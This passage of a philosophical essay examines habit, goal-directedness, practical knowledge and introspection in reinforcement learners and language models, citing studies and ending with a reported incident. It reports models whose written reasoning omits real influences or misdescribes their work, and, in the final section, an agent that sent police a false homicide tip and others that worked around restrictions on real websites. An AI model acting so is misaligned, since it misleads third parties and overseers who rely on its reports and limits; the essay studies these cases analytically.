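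The problem is worse in humans. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack even after eating their fill of it, while people who had trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to reproduce the difference, and two of them suggested that one day of training was enough to form habits. In *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026), Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food, perhaps to eat later. They used money rather than food, and devalued one of two rewards by turning it into a loss. Among 107 students, longer training made no difference, and most behaved as though they were pursuing the outcome. Habit-like pressing was more common among students for whom the devaluation had worked less well or who had misunderstood it.

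*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with the other test, at least in people. Someone who keeps pressing may have a habit, or may have a goal that the experimenter didn't think of. With a computer program, we can at least look at what it has stored.

### Learning from reward

In supervised learning, a program receives the right answer after each attempt and adjusts itself to come closer next time. In reinforcement learning, it receives only a number, called a reward. At each step the program observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, receives a reward and enters a new state. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action in each state, and the best policy earns the most reward over the whole sequence of steps, which may mean giving up some reward now.

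A *model-free* learner stores a single number for each action in each state, which estimates how much reward will follow from taking that action there. The best-known method, Q-learning, corrects the number after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of action a in state s, R is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The part in square brackets is the error, and the learning rate α is the fraction of that error that the learner corrects each time.

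A *model-based* learner also stores what its actions lead to. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) illustrates this with R-Max, an algorithm that keeps one table of the expected state after each action and another of the expected reward in each state. To choose an action, it works through the possible sequences of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the expected rewards for each, and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total.

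These methods correspond to the two kinds of control in animals. Dezfouli and Balleine call model-based learning an elegant description of goal-directed action, though they say it has trouble explaining how habits develop. A model-free learner behaves more like an animal with a habit, because it acts on a value that summarises past success without any information about what that success was. Animals may use both kinds of control. On Dickinson and Pérez's account, a goal-directed system and a habit system run in parallel, and their effects on behaviour add up.

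### Food at 10, water at 6

Suppose a program can press a left lever for food worth 10 or a right lever for water worth 6. It always picks the lever with the higher value, and it has trained long enough that its stored values are accurate. Then the food spoils and is worth 0.

If the program is model-based, it has stored that the left lever leads to food and that food is worth 10. If it then finds spoiled food away from the levers, it changes the value of food to 0. The next time it compares the levers, it gets 0 for the left and 6 for the right, so it switches to the right lever without ever having pressed the left one for spoiled food.

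The model-free program has stored only "left, 10" and "right, 6". Eating spoiled food elsewhere changes neither number, so it presses the left lever. Each choice ends the episode, so there is no later reward to count, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new value is 10 + 0.1 × (0 − 10), or 9. Since 9 is still more than 6, it presses left again. Its stored value for the left lever falls as follows:

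10 → 9 → 8.1 → 7.29 → 6.56 → 5.90

After five trials with spoiled food, counting the first, the value is below 6, and the program picks water on the sixth.

The number five depends on the learning rate. At 0.01 the program would need 51 trials, and at 0.5 it would need only one. So switching quickly doesn't prove that a learner is goal-directed, because a model-free learner with a high learning rate might also switch after a single bad meal.

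This is why Adams and Dickinson gave the rats no food in the final test. A press that produces nothing gives a model-free learner a reward of 0 whichever food it has come to dislike, so the value of pressing would fall equally quickly in both groups, and they would press equally often. A model-based learner would press less from the start if it had come to dislike the lever's food. Adams and Dickinson found this difference between the groups.

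The same example explains the thirsty rats. A model-based learner can use the value of sugar water to a thirsty animal only if that value is in its table, and a rat that has never drunk sugar water while thirsty may not have it. If someone swaps the levers, even a model-based learner has to learn about the swap before it can change its behaviour. Its advantage is that it can separately revise what an action leads to and what the result is worth.

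### Butlin on what makes a learner an agent

Butlin thinks both kinds of learner are agents. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory that behaviour is action if thought governs it. For thought to govern behaviour, a system must have learned to produce that behaviour when in a certain internal state, partly because the state correlates with some feature of the world. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets because they are good to eat meets this condition.

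Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets it too. Supervised training gives AlexNet internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas, for instance, and connects those patterns to the label "panda". But AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a thing can have a function without being an agent, as a heart does.

According to Butlin, AlexNet is not sensitive to *instrumental value*, the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. Its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and its training only compares that answer with the right one. Reinforcement learning, however, can teach a program to do something that brings no reward in itself. Suppose that a program gets no reward for opening a door but a reward of 10 for then pressing a lever behind it. All its stored values start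 at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and later rewards are not discounted. On the first run, the value of pressing the lever rises to 1 while the value of opening the door stays at 0. On the second run, the value of opening the door rises to 0.1, because it led to a state where the program could do something worth 1. On the third run, it rises to 0.28, as the program learns to open the door because this lets it reach the lever.

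For Butlin, then, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively, in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. This is an account of minimal agency, and it has some surprising results:

- A model-free learner qualifies, so acting from habit is still acting.
- The program that chose between food and water doesn't qualify if each choice brings it back to the same two levers, because its choices make no difference to what it faces next.
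- A chess computer that searches ahead using only rules its programmers gave it doesn't qualify, because it hasn't learned.
- A program that engineers freeze after training still qualifies, because its outputs still come from the right kind of learning.

Butlin can also answer the enactivists, who hold that nothing can have a goal unless it has something to lose. He argues that learning can create a standard of success, much as natural selection gives the heart a function. The program's goal is to gain reward because that is what its learning promoted, and it can fail to do so even if it loses nothing as a result.

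The most doubtful part of the account concerns copies. Someone could record what a trained reinforcement learner does in every state and use supervised learning to make a second program do the same. Butlin denies that the second program is an agent, because its own training never depended on the consequences of its outputs. It would open the door only because the first program did. But if the two programs respond identically in every situation, no devaluation test could distinguish them. A system's history may well determine what its goal is, if it has one, but it seems a weak reason to say that one program opens the door and the other merely produces the same output.

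*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a stricter view, on which the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions, that is, to represent what would happen if they did something. A purely model-free learner lacks this ability. People who act from habit can still count as agents on this view, since they have the ability even when they aren't using it. The dispute is therefore about creatures and programs that have only habits. Ordinary judgement is less help with these, because we rarely meet a creature that acts from habit and that we are sure has no goals.

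Butlin also applied his account to language models. He argued in 2022 that a model that has learned only to predict the next word isn't an agent, because during training its predictions don't affect which text comes next. When people use the model to write a paragraph, each word does affect what follows, but the model hasn't learned to exploit this. He added that a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it predicted how users would respond, evaluated the conversations that might result, and chose its words accordingly. Developers now often train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where each step affects what the model can do next. Butlin's argument about next-word prediction doesn't exclude those models, and they plausibly meet his conditions.

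### Does looking ahead amount to having reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about learners that use a model to search ahead. He says that they are capable of something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. One can set out the argument in this way:

1. A reason for an action is a fact that counts in favour of it, given the agent's goals.
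2. That the left lever leads to food, and that food has a high value, are facts of this kind.
3. A model-based learner represents these facts and selects its action on the basis of them.
4. So it acts for reasons.

A model-free learner doesn't meet the third condition. Its stored value of 10 reflects the fact that the lever leads to food but doesn't represent that fact.

Dung objects that this describes only goal-directed control, which he distinguishes from acting for reasons. He says that in the tradition of Davidson, reasons must be mental states of the agent as a whole. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain's motor system calculates where different movements would take her hand, but she isn't aware of these calculations and can't reflect on them. If calculating outcomes were enough for acting for reasons, such movements might count as intentional actions because of processes she knows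 nothing about.

Butlin's earlier paper offers a plausible answer to part of this objection. He ascribes goals to whole systems because the whole system interacts with its environment over time. The search in a model-based program selects what the whole program does, while the motor system only works out the details of a reach the person has already decided on. Someone who accepts this distinction can count the program's search as acting for reasons without saying the same of the motor system.

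Besides ownership in this sense, Dung also requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons. To have beliefs, a system must be able to combine its information about the world with different desires and with other information, the information must have some structure, and the system must adjust it in light of new evidence. Dung thinks some present or near-future model-based learners could conceivably meet these demanding conditions, so his disagreement with Butlin is mostly about reflection.

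Davidson's own position is somewhere between them, since he supposes only that the cook who adds sage to his stew could have gone through the reasoning. A food-seeking program with two tables cannot go through such reasoning, however long it runs.

Hurley's *Making sense of animals* gives a reason to resist the demand for reflection. She argues that animals can have their own reasons for acting without full conceptual abilities, provided that they can make mistakes and their reasons are connected to one another in the right way. An animal might be able to reason in one context, such as dealing with rivals, but not use the same reasoning elsewhere. On this view, a simple model-based learner could perhaps have reasons of a limited kind, since it can make mistakes, for instance when its table is out of date. *Two ways of relating to (and acting for) reasons* likewise treats taking a reason to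 be one's own as only one way in which an agent can relate to it.

Dung's objection also doesn't establish that the program has no reasons, because he says only that belief and reflection together are *sufficient* for acting for reasons. He leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in some less sophisticated way. If it could, searching ahead with a learned model may be one such way. Dung does give a good reason not to equate searching ahead with reflecting on one's reasons.

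### A wall in a text grid

A language model agent doesn't have separate tables of outcomes and rewards, so we can't look up what it expects and what it values. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate both, along with the agent's choices, in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. They adapted a set-up that Raghu Arghal and colleagues had used earlier in 2026 to evaluate goal-directedness in language models.

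The agent, OpenAI's model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a nine-by-nine grid made of text characters. It had to pick up a key and pass through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it had the key, reasoned in words, and chose left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. They also forced the model to choose before reasoning, and compared that choice with the one it made after reasoning.

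They measured beliefs in two ways. One was to ask the model directly about its surroundings, for example whether there was a wall to its left. The other was to train probes, small programs that try to read facts such as the agent's position from the model's internal activity. To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a set of choices to the values that would best explain them. They could then calculate the *belief–action gap*:

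R = max over a′ of E[g(T(s, a′))] − E[g(T(s, a))]

In this formula, a is the action the model chose, T(s, a) is the state it leads to from s, and g is the estimated value of that state. E is an average over the states the agent might be in, weighted by the beliefs the probes find. So R is how much less value the chosen action has than the best available action, given those beliefs. If an agent knew that food was worth 0 and water 6, and still chose food, R would be 6.

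The average gap was 0.467 before reasoning and 0.268 after it. Better knowledge of the grid doesn't seem to explain the improvement, because the probes found the agent's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent after. In the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both times, the gap was still 0.514 before reasoning and 0.288 after it. Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model turns information into action, not from a lack of information.

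These figures depend heavily on estimates of what the agent valued, which are not very good. The agent had four actions to choose from, so a random guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. In new cases, the value model predicted the agent's choice correctly 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from errors in these estimates. The gap may also have shrunk partly because the value model fitted the choices made after reasoning better.

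The model's reports are stronger evidence, since they don't depend on those estimates. In three cases it correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. Okcu and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. The researchers also interrupted the model as it reasoned and made it choose an action, to track which one it favoured. In 161 instances its preference moved from a best action to a worse one, and in 66 of these it answered all six questions about its current surroundings correctly both before and after. Across all 682 changes of preference, the accuracy of any of the six answers changed only 14 times.

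The preference usually settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where the text contained an explicit decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens (words or parts of words) earlier. The written reasoning still made a difference. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model the start of its reasoning from a different decision, it favoured the action that matched that text, with an average probability of about 0.6 to 0.67. They also added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model then switched every time if its probability for the action it would otherwise have taken was below 0.7, and 62.5 per cent of the time if that probability was at least 0.95. Most of their direct edits to its internal activity had little effect.

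Humans can also know one thing and do another. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior* reports that in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, knowledge of what an action brings about did not match whether they performed it. But a gap between belief and action doesn't have to come from habit. The language model may have misapplied the information it had, or lost track of it while choosing, and Okcu and colleagues say their measurements don't identify the cause of each failure.

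They also didn't change the value of anything, so the study can't show whether the model chooses its moves for the sake of the goal. A closer equivalent of the rat experiment would first train a model on a grid with two different goals, then teach it somewhere else that one of them had become worthless. If it avoided that goal on its first attempt back in the grid, before any new reward or reminder, a stored habit could not explain the change.

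## A chatbot asked whether it meant what it said

An easy way to find out whether someone did something on purpose is to ask them. Anscombe based her account of action on the question "Why?" In her best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house, and asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people who live there. Each answer gives a further description of what he is doing intentionally. If he said instead that he had no idea he was pumping water, he would not be pumping it intentionally, even if he had some other reason for moving his arm.

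A language model will also answer when asked why it wrote something. But it has learned from a lot of text in which people explain themselves, so it could give a sensible answer whatever caused its behaviour. People may sometimes do the same. To judge such answers, we need to know what kind of knowledge agents are supposed to have of their own actions, and how to check it without asking them more questions.

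### Knowing without looking

Anscombe called an agent's knowledge of what she is doing, and why, practical knowledge. A person writing on a board knows what she is writing without looking, though she would have to look to know what somebody else was writing. This isn't enough to make knowledge practical, since people also know where their legs are without looking. Practical knowledge also sets a standard for the action. Anscombe imagines a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. If the detective's record doesn't match the basket, the record is wrong, but if the shopper's list doesn't match it, he has bought the wrong thing.

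The example of the man at the pump seems to show that people can't do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two weaknesses in this argument. First, people say "I didn't realise" when they were completely unaware, so the example shows only that agents need some awareness of what they are doing, which may fall short of knowledge. Second, asking someone why he is pumping water tells him that he is pumping it, so he may know this only because he was asked.

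Davidson objected with the example of a man who presses hard on a page to make ten legible carbon copies. The man doesn't know, or even confidently believe, that the pressure is reaching the bottom sheet. But if it is, Davidson says, he is making ten copies intentionally.

Anscombe's defenders reply that whether he knows he is making ten copies depends on whether he gets another try. If he can check the copies and redo the faint ones, he may well know it, just as someone can know that she is crossing a street even if she never reaches the other side. If he has only one attempt, his success may be too lucky to be intentional. This reply doesn't work for the philosopher John Schwenkler's variation on the pump example. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which. His happens to be sound. He is in full control and is filling it on purpose, but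 the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it.

Davidson proposed a weaker condition, that an agent must know what he is doing under at least one description under which he does it intentionally. The copier knows that he is writing, and the man at the cistern knows that he is pumping. This seems about right, and it is still a real requirement. Someone who says a word on purpose should at least know that she meant to say something.

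Anscombe wrote little about where this knowledge comes from. Sarah Paul thinks people know what they intend and quickly infer, without noticing, what they must be doing. Peter Carruthers goes further and argues that people work out their own actions the way they work out other people's, but with more information. If he is right, people's answers to "Why?" should sometimes be wrong in the same way as guesses about other people.

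### Reasons for choices nobody made

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed many experiments in which people gave reasons that could not have been their real ones. In one of their own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and none mentioned position.

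Critics have found serious problems with the methods in some of this research, and Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion was fairly modest. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought that people interpret themselves instead of observing their mental processes directly, but accepted that these interpretations are often correct.

In a more striking example from 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they asked the participant to explain the choice while looking at the chosen photograph. On a few of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the participant had rejected. Participants noticed the switch at once on about 13 per cent of the trials where it happened, and on no more than 26 per cent counting those who said afterwards that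 they had suspected something. Participants who didn't notice often explained why they preferred the face in front of them, sometimes citing features that the face they had chosen didn't have.

Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. It also appeared in later experiments with the taste of jam and answers to moral questions, so it doesn't depend on photographs. However, how often people notice the switch varies a good deal, and some participants may notice it but be too polite or embarrassed to say so.

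### The feeling of having done it

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of controlling one's own actions and their effects. Daniel Wegner argued that this experience arises from an interpretation. On his account, people feel that they caused an action if a thought about it came just before, the thought fits the action, and they know of no other likely cause.

Wegner and Thalia Wheatley tested the first of these conditions in 1999. A participant and an accomplice of the experimenters used a board fixed to a computer mouse to move a cursor together around a screen full of objects. They were supposed to stop it about every 30 seconds. On some trials the accomplice secretly forced it to stop on a particular object, such as a swan. The participant heard the word "swan" through headphones 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it. Participants rated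 their intention to make the stop higher when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds before it than when they heard it 30 seconds before or 1 second after.

The experiment is evidence that timing affects people's judgements about what they meant to do. It is weaker evidence of an illusion, because the participant's hand was also on the board, so it would not be absurd for her to think she had helped stop the cursor. Wegner drew the much stronger conclusion that conscious intentions only preview actions and don't cause them. That doesn't follow, since a feeling of control that is sometimes mistaken can still be right most of the time.

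Most researchers now reject Wegner's model, partly because the sense of agency also seems to depend on how the brain controls movement. The main alternative is the comparator model:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. It uses the copy to predict how the body will move.
3. It compares the prediction with the intended movement, and with what the senses then report.
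4. A match produces a sense of agency, while a mismatch disrupts it and helps to correct the movement.

Patrick Haggard and colleagues wanted to measure the sense of agency without asking people to talk about it. In an experiment published in 2002, participants pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and used a fast-moving clock hand to judge when each had happened. Compared with trials that contained only a key press or only a tone, they judged the press to be 15 milliseconds later and the tone 46 milliseconds earlier. The two therefore seemed 61 milliseconds closer together, an effect Haggard called intentional binding. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed 58 milliseconds further apart.

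It is now doubtful that binding measures intention. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues found about as much binding when people in virtual reality watched a hand press the button as when they pressed it themselves. Binding may therefore come from seeing one event as the cause of another, regardless of who or what produced the first event.

Many researchers now combine the two models. They distinguish a thin feeling of control during an action, which the comparator model explains fairly well, from a judgement about the action afterwards, which is open to the distortions Wegner described. Neither the feeling nor the judgement has to match the person's actual control. Gao and Nkoulou Mvondo (2026) note in *Rethinking personhood and agency* that people tend to feel less in control when they see an AI system as more of an agent, even if their actual control is the same.

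### A word put in the model's mouth

Asking a chatbot whether it meant what it said tests only the second of these, a judgement made afterwards. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) introduces a way to test what such a judgement depends on. Lindsey works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and could therefore change a model's internal activity as well as its text.

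In the experiment, the model reads a sentence, and the user asks which word comes to mind. The experimenter writes the model's answer for it, using a random word such as "bread". Developers call this a prefill. The user then asks whether the model meant to say that or said it by accident. Models usually reply, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out that "bread" would have been an odd response, or by consulting what it had computed, before that response, about what it was going to say. To distinguish these, Lindsey needed to change the earlier computation without changing the text. He recorded the model's activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) when it was asked to talk about bread, and subtracted its average activations when it was asked about other things. The difference served as a representation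 of bread, which he could add to the model's activations while it read the sentence.

He did this for 50 pairs of sentences and words. When he added the representation of the prefilled word, the model called the word an accident less often. Adding the representation of some other word didn't have this effect, so the interference wasn't just confusing the model. Adding the right representation after the prefilled word, at the user's question, didn't work either. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, to make sure he hadn't made it misread the text.

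Lindsey compared nine Claude models released up to 2025. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable of them, but many of the others showed it to some extent. The effect also depended on where in the network he added the representation. Adding it slightly past the halfway point worked best.

When the model accepted the word, it made up a reason for having thought of it. This closely resembles choice blindness, since the model was defending a choice somebody else had made. In one of Lindsey's examples, it claimed to have meant "bread", then noticed that its explanation was bizarre and retracted the claim.

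### Does the thought have to come first?

Lindsey's discussion of the experiment doesn't mention Wegner, but the results resemble Wegner and Wheatley's. Their participants were more inclined to say they had intended a stop if they heard the word shortly before it than just after. Similarly, Lindsey's models were more inclined to say they had intended a word if its representation came before it, but not if it came afterwards. In both experiments the earlier thought wasn't the cause, because the accomplice stopped the cursor and the experimenter wrote the word. Both suggest that a judgement of "I meant to" depends partly on whether a fitting thought came first, and can be wrong when that thought didn't cause the action.

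Later research complicates the comparison. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B vague requests such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". They told it to answer and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. As a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for each word and uses them to write later words. After the answer was complete, G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for the vague request with those for a specific one, such as a request to describe haggis.

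If the model had freely chosen another food, the swap could make it wrongly report that someone else had written the beginning of its answer. This happened with at least one timing of the swap in all eight topics they tried. They also ran the experiment in reverse on five topics, beginning the model's answer to a vague request with words like "Haggis is". The model then gave a probability between 0.56 and 0.99 to the correct report that it hadn't written the beginning. After they swapped in the stored results for the matching specific request, that probability fell below 0.01 in four topics and to 0.16 in the fifth.

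So an intervention made after the answer can still change the verdict, as long as it alters what the model has stored about the time before the answer. The closest human equivalent would be changing someone's memory of what she was thinking before she spoke. Wegner's condition may need the same correction, since a person who judges an action afterwards also has to rely on her memory of what came before it.

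G. and Lindsey believe the model compares its answer with a stored intention, but their findings also fit a simpler explanation. The stored results for "Describe haggis" contain information about both the request and what the model was going to say. After the swap, the model may treat the user as having asked about haggis, and so judge that an answer about haggis fits. This objection applies less to the inserted-word experiment, because the model could still copy out the original sentence.

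### Noticing a disturbance without knowing what it is

Lindsey also told models that he might inject a "thought" into their activations, and asked whether they noticed one and what it was about. At the best setting, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to notice one. Macar, Yang and colleagues write in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that this ability seems to come largely from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

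Naming the injected concept is weaker evidence of introspection than it seems. *Introspection or entropy?* gives the example of a crude autocomplete program altered to make the word "bunnies" more likely. It may complete "I am thinking about" with "bunnies" without introspecting. Injecting a concept into a language model likewise makes the model more likely to talk about that concept. Detecting that an injection has occurred is harder to explain this way, because the word "yes" has no particular connection to bunnies.

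In March 2026, Lederman and Mahowald of the University of Texas at Austin separated the two abilities in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The rates varied with where in the network they made the injection, and the table gives the lowest and highest.

| Model | Said it noticed an injection | Named the right concept |
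|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 3.6 to 53.9% | 1.3 to 13.9% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3 to 31.7% | 0.7 to 12.9% |

Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 with Qwen and 50 with Llama). But "apple" made up 74.8 per cent of Qwen's wrong guesses about the injected concept, and it was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The wrong guesses didn't resemble the injected concepts, as they should have if the models had partial information about them.

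Two further results support the same conclusion. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was in the middle or later parts of the network. Correct guesses also came later in the answer than wrong ones, perhaps because the injection took time to push the model towards the word. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened without reliably identifying what. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people notice something real and then make up the details.

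Even Qwen's reports of detecting an injection partly reflect a tendency to say yes. With one setting of the injection, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also said yes 16.3 per cent of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injection in itself more often than it made either of these claims, so it probably does detect some injections, but fewer than the rates in the table suggest.

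This doesn't undermine the inserted-word experiment, where the content clearly mattered, since only the representation of the right word made the model accept "bread". A model may be able to check whether a word fits its earlier activity without being able to report what that activity was about. Lindsey found that the two tasks were most sensitive to different parts of the network, which also suggests they use different mechanisms.

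In ordinary use, a model may rely on neither. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models whether they had written earlier parts of a conversation. The answers depended heavily on surface features such as style and formatting, and some models were more likely to claim successful programming work than failed work. A person who judged her past this way would be doing what Carruthers describes, with the usual self-serving bias.

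### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Anscombe's question was "Why?", which an agent can't answer just by saying that it meant what it did. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influences their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that hardly ever mentioned the pattern.

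Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning may leave out something that matters. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent.

Models can also be wrong about how they calculate. In another Anthropic study from 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by estimating the sum and separately working out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, it described the school method of carrying the 1. This mistake is poor evidence against practical knowledge, though, because Anscombe's question is about the reason for an action, not its mechanism. The man at the pump can say why he is moving his arm without knowing which nerves are involved.

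The hints are a better test than the pattern of (A)s. A professor's opinion is a reason for choosing an answer, and a person who relied on it could normally say so. The pattern is more like the position of the stockings, which influenced the shoppers even though they would not have counted it as a reason to choose a pair.

Some results are more favourable to the models. Lindsey describes an experiment in which Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to make choices by giving considerations particular weights. The researchers picked the weights at random, so the models couldn't have learned them from what people usually say about such choices. The models could still report the weights accurately without seeing the choices they had made, and further training improved the reports. Written reasoning can also be one cause of a model's choice, as in the text-grid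 experiment, while leaving out other causes.

### How close this comes to practical knowledge

The text of the conversation was the same whether or not Lindsey inserted the word beforehand, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its internal activity. In that respect the answer resembles knowledge without observation. An experimenter could deceive the model, but this doesn't count against the resemblance, just as optical illusions don't show that people can't see. The greater problem is that the ability is weak even at its best. Lindsey calls the abilities in his experiments highly unreliable.

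The shopper's list guides his shopping, whereas the model gives its verdict after producing the word. In G. and Lindsey's experiment, the swap still worked when they made it just before the verdict, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report the result. If so, the model is more like a detective who has found the shopper's list and compares it with the basket. Anscombe would not call that practical knowledge. Paul's account is easier to satisfy, because it allows people to infer what they are doing from what they intend, but the inference must still start from an intention.

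It is uncertain whether the model has an intention. G. and Lindsey ran each vague request 50 times, and the version of Llama trained as an assistant returned to the same topic much more often than the version without that training. When they began its answer with a different topic, it became less certain how to continue. It looks as if the model had settled on a topic in advance, and Bratman thought that intentions settle things in advance. But Anscombe distinguished intentions from predictions. "I am going to be sick" is normally a prediction, while "I am going for a walk" normally expresses an intention. A model's stored expectation about its next words could be either, and some philosophers deny that drawing words from a set of probabilities is choosing. The expectation would look more like an intention if the model treated a departure from it as a mistake and corrected course. Lindsey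 says that Claude models are fairly good at turning away from prefilled text that is out of character, but they have been trained to resist such text, and being out of character isn't the same as being contrary to a plan.

Nobody can insert the thought of a particular word into a person's brain, so humans have never taken quite the same test. In the nearest equivalent, published in 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues electrically stimulated part of the parietal cortex in patients who were awake during brain surgery. The patients reported wanting to move, and with stronger stimulation some believed they had moved, although their muscles had stayed inactive. Together with choice blindness, this makes it likely that people would also claim a word as their own if someone could insert the right thought first. If practical knowledge had to be immune to such interference, humans probably wouldn't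 have it either.

Humans still seem to explain themselves better than the models do in one way. The shoppers and the people looking at photographs gave wrong explanations for choices where they had little reason to prefer either option. It would be much more surprising if the man at the pump were wrong about why he was pumping, because he could hardly have got the poison and found the right house without knowing his purpose. The models that left out the professor's opinion had a clear reason for their answers and failed to report it.

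## A false police tip and intention in a language model agent

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller language models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Nobody had told it to contact the police. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had instructed it to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site that invites tips from the public.

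Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) gives the text of the tip. The model wrote that it "may have information regarding this case" and that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the site gave no description of the killer. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant, left the name and contact fields empty, and submitted the form. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms.

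The site's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incident with other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) reports that the disclosures still prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems.

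Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content, "rather than trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal". This is a claim about the model's intention. The company has an interest in the innocent reading. It also says its view may change with further analysis.

### What the model did, under four descriptions

On Davidson's view, the model did one thing, if it did anything, and people can describe it in several ways:

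- It submitted a web form.
- It carried out an example task.
- It gave the police false information.
- It misled the police.

The last description is wrong, because nobody believed the tip or even investigated it. At most, the model *tried* to mislead the police. Trying to do something requires intending to do it, so anyone who says the model tried has to show that it had that intention. Saying that it gave the police false information requires no such evidence, since the information was false whatever the model intended.

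The model's action is most plausibly intentional under the first two descriptions, because its task was to invent tasks and perform them. The third is harder to judge. A woman whose employer asks her to try out the complaint forms on some shopping sites might write a realistic complaint about a broken kettle and click "send" without considering that a clerk will read it. She would have written and sent the complaint intentionally but misinformed the shop unintentionally. If she realised that a clerk would read it and sent it anyway, she would be more like Knobe's chairman, and many people would say she misinformed the shop on purpose.

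So a lot depends on whether the model took account of the people who would read the tip, and the text is ambiguous on this. The model adapted its message to the page by naming the street, as a person trying to sound credible would. But it also mentioned a description that didn't exist and asked for a reply without saying where to send it. Both look like stock phrases from other tips. The empty contact fields are weak evidence either way, because the model had instructions not to enter personal data, and an anonymous tip can mislead detectives too.

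Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit this explanation well, because the model's instructions did not forbid submitting forms. Fortune mentions another case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission, which sounds more like exceeding a limit.

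### Bratman on what intentions do

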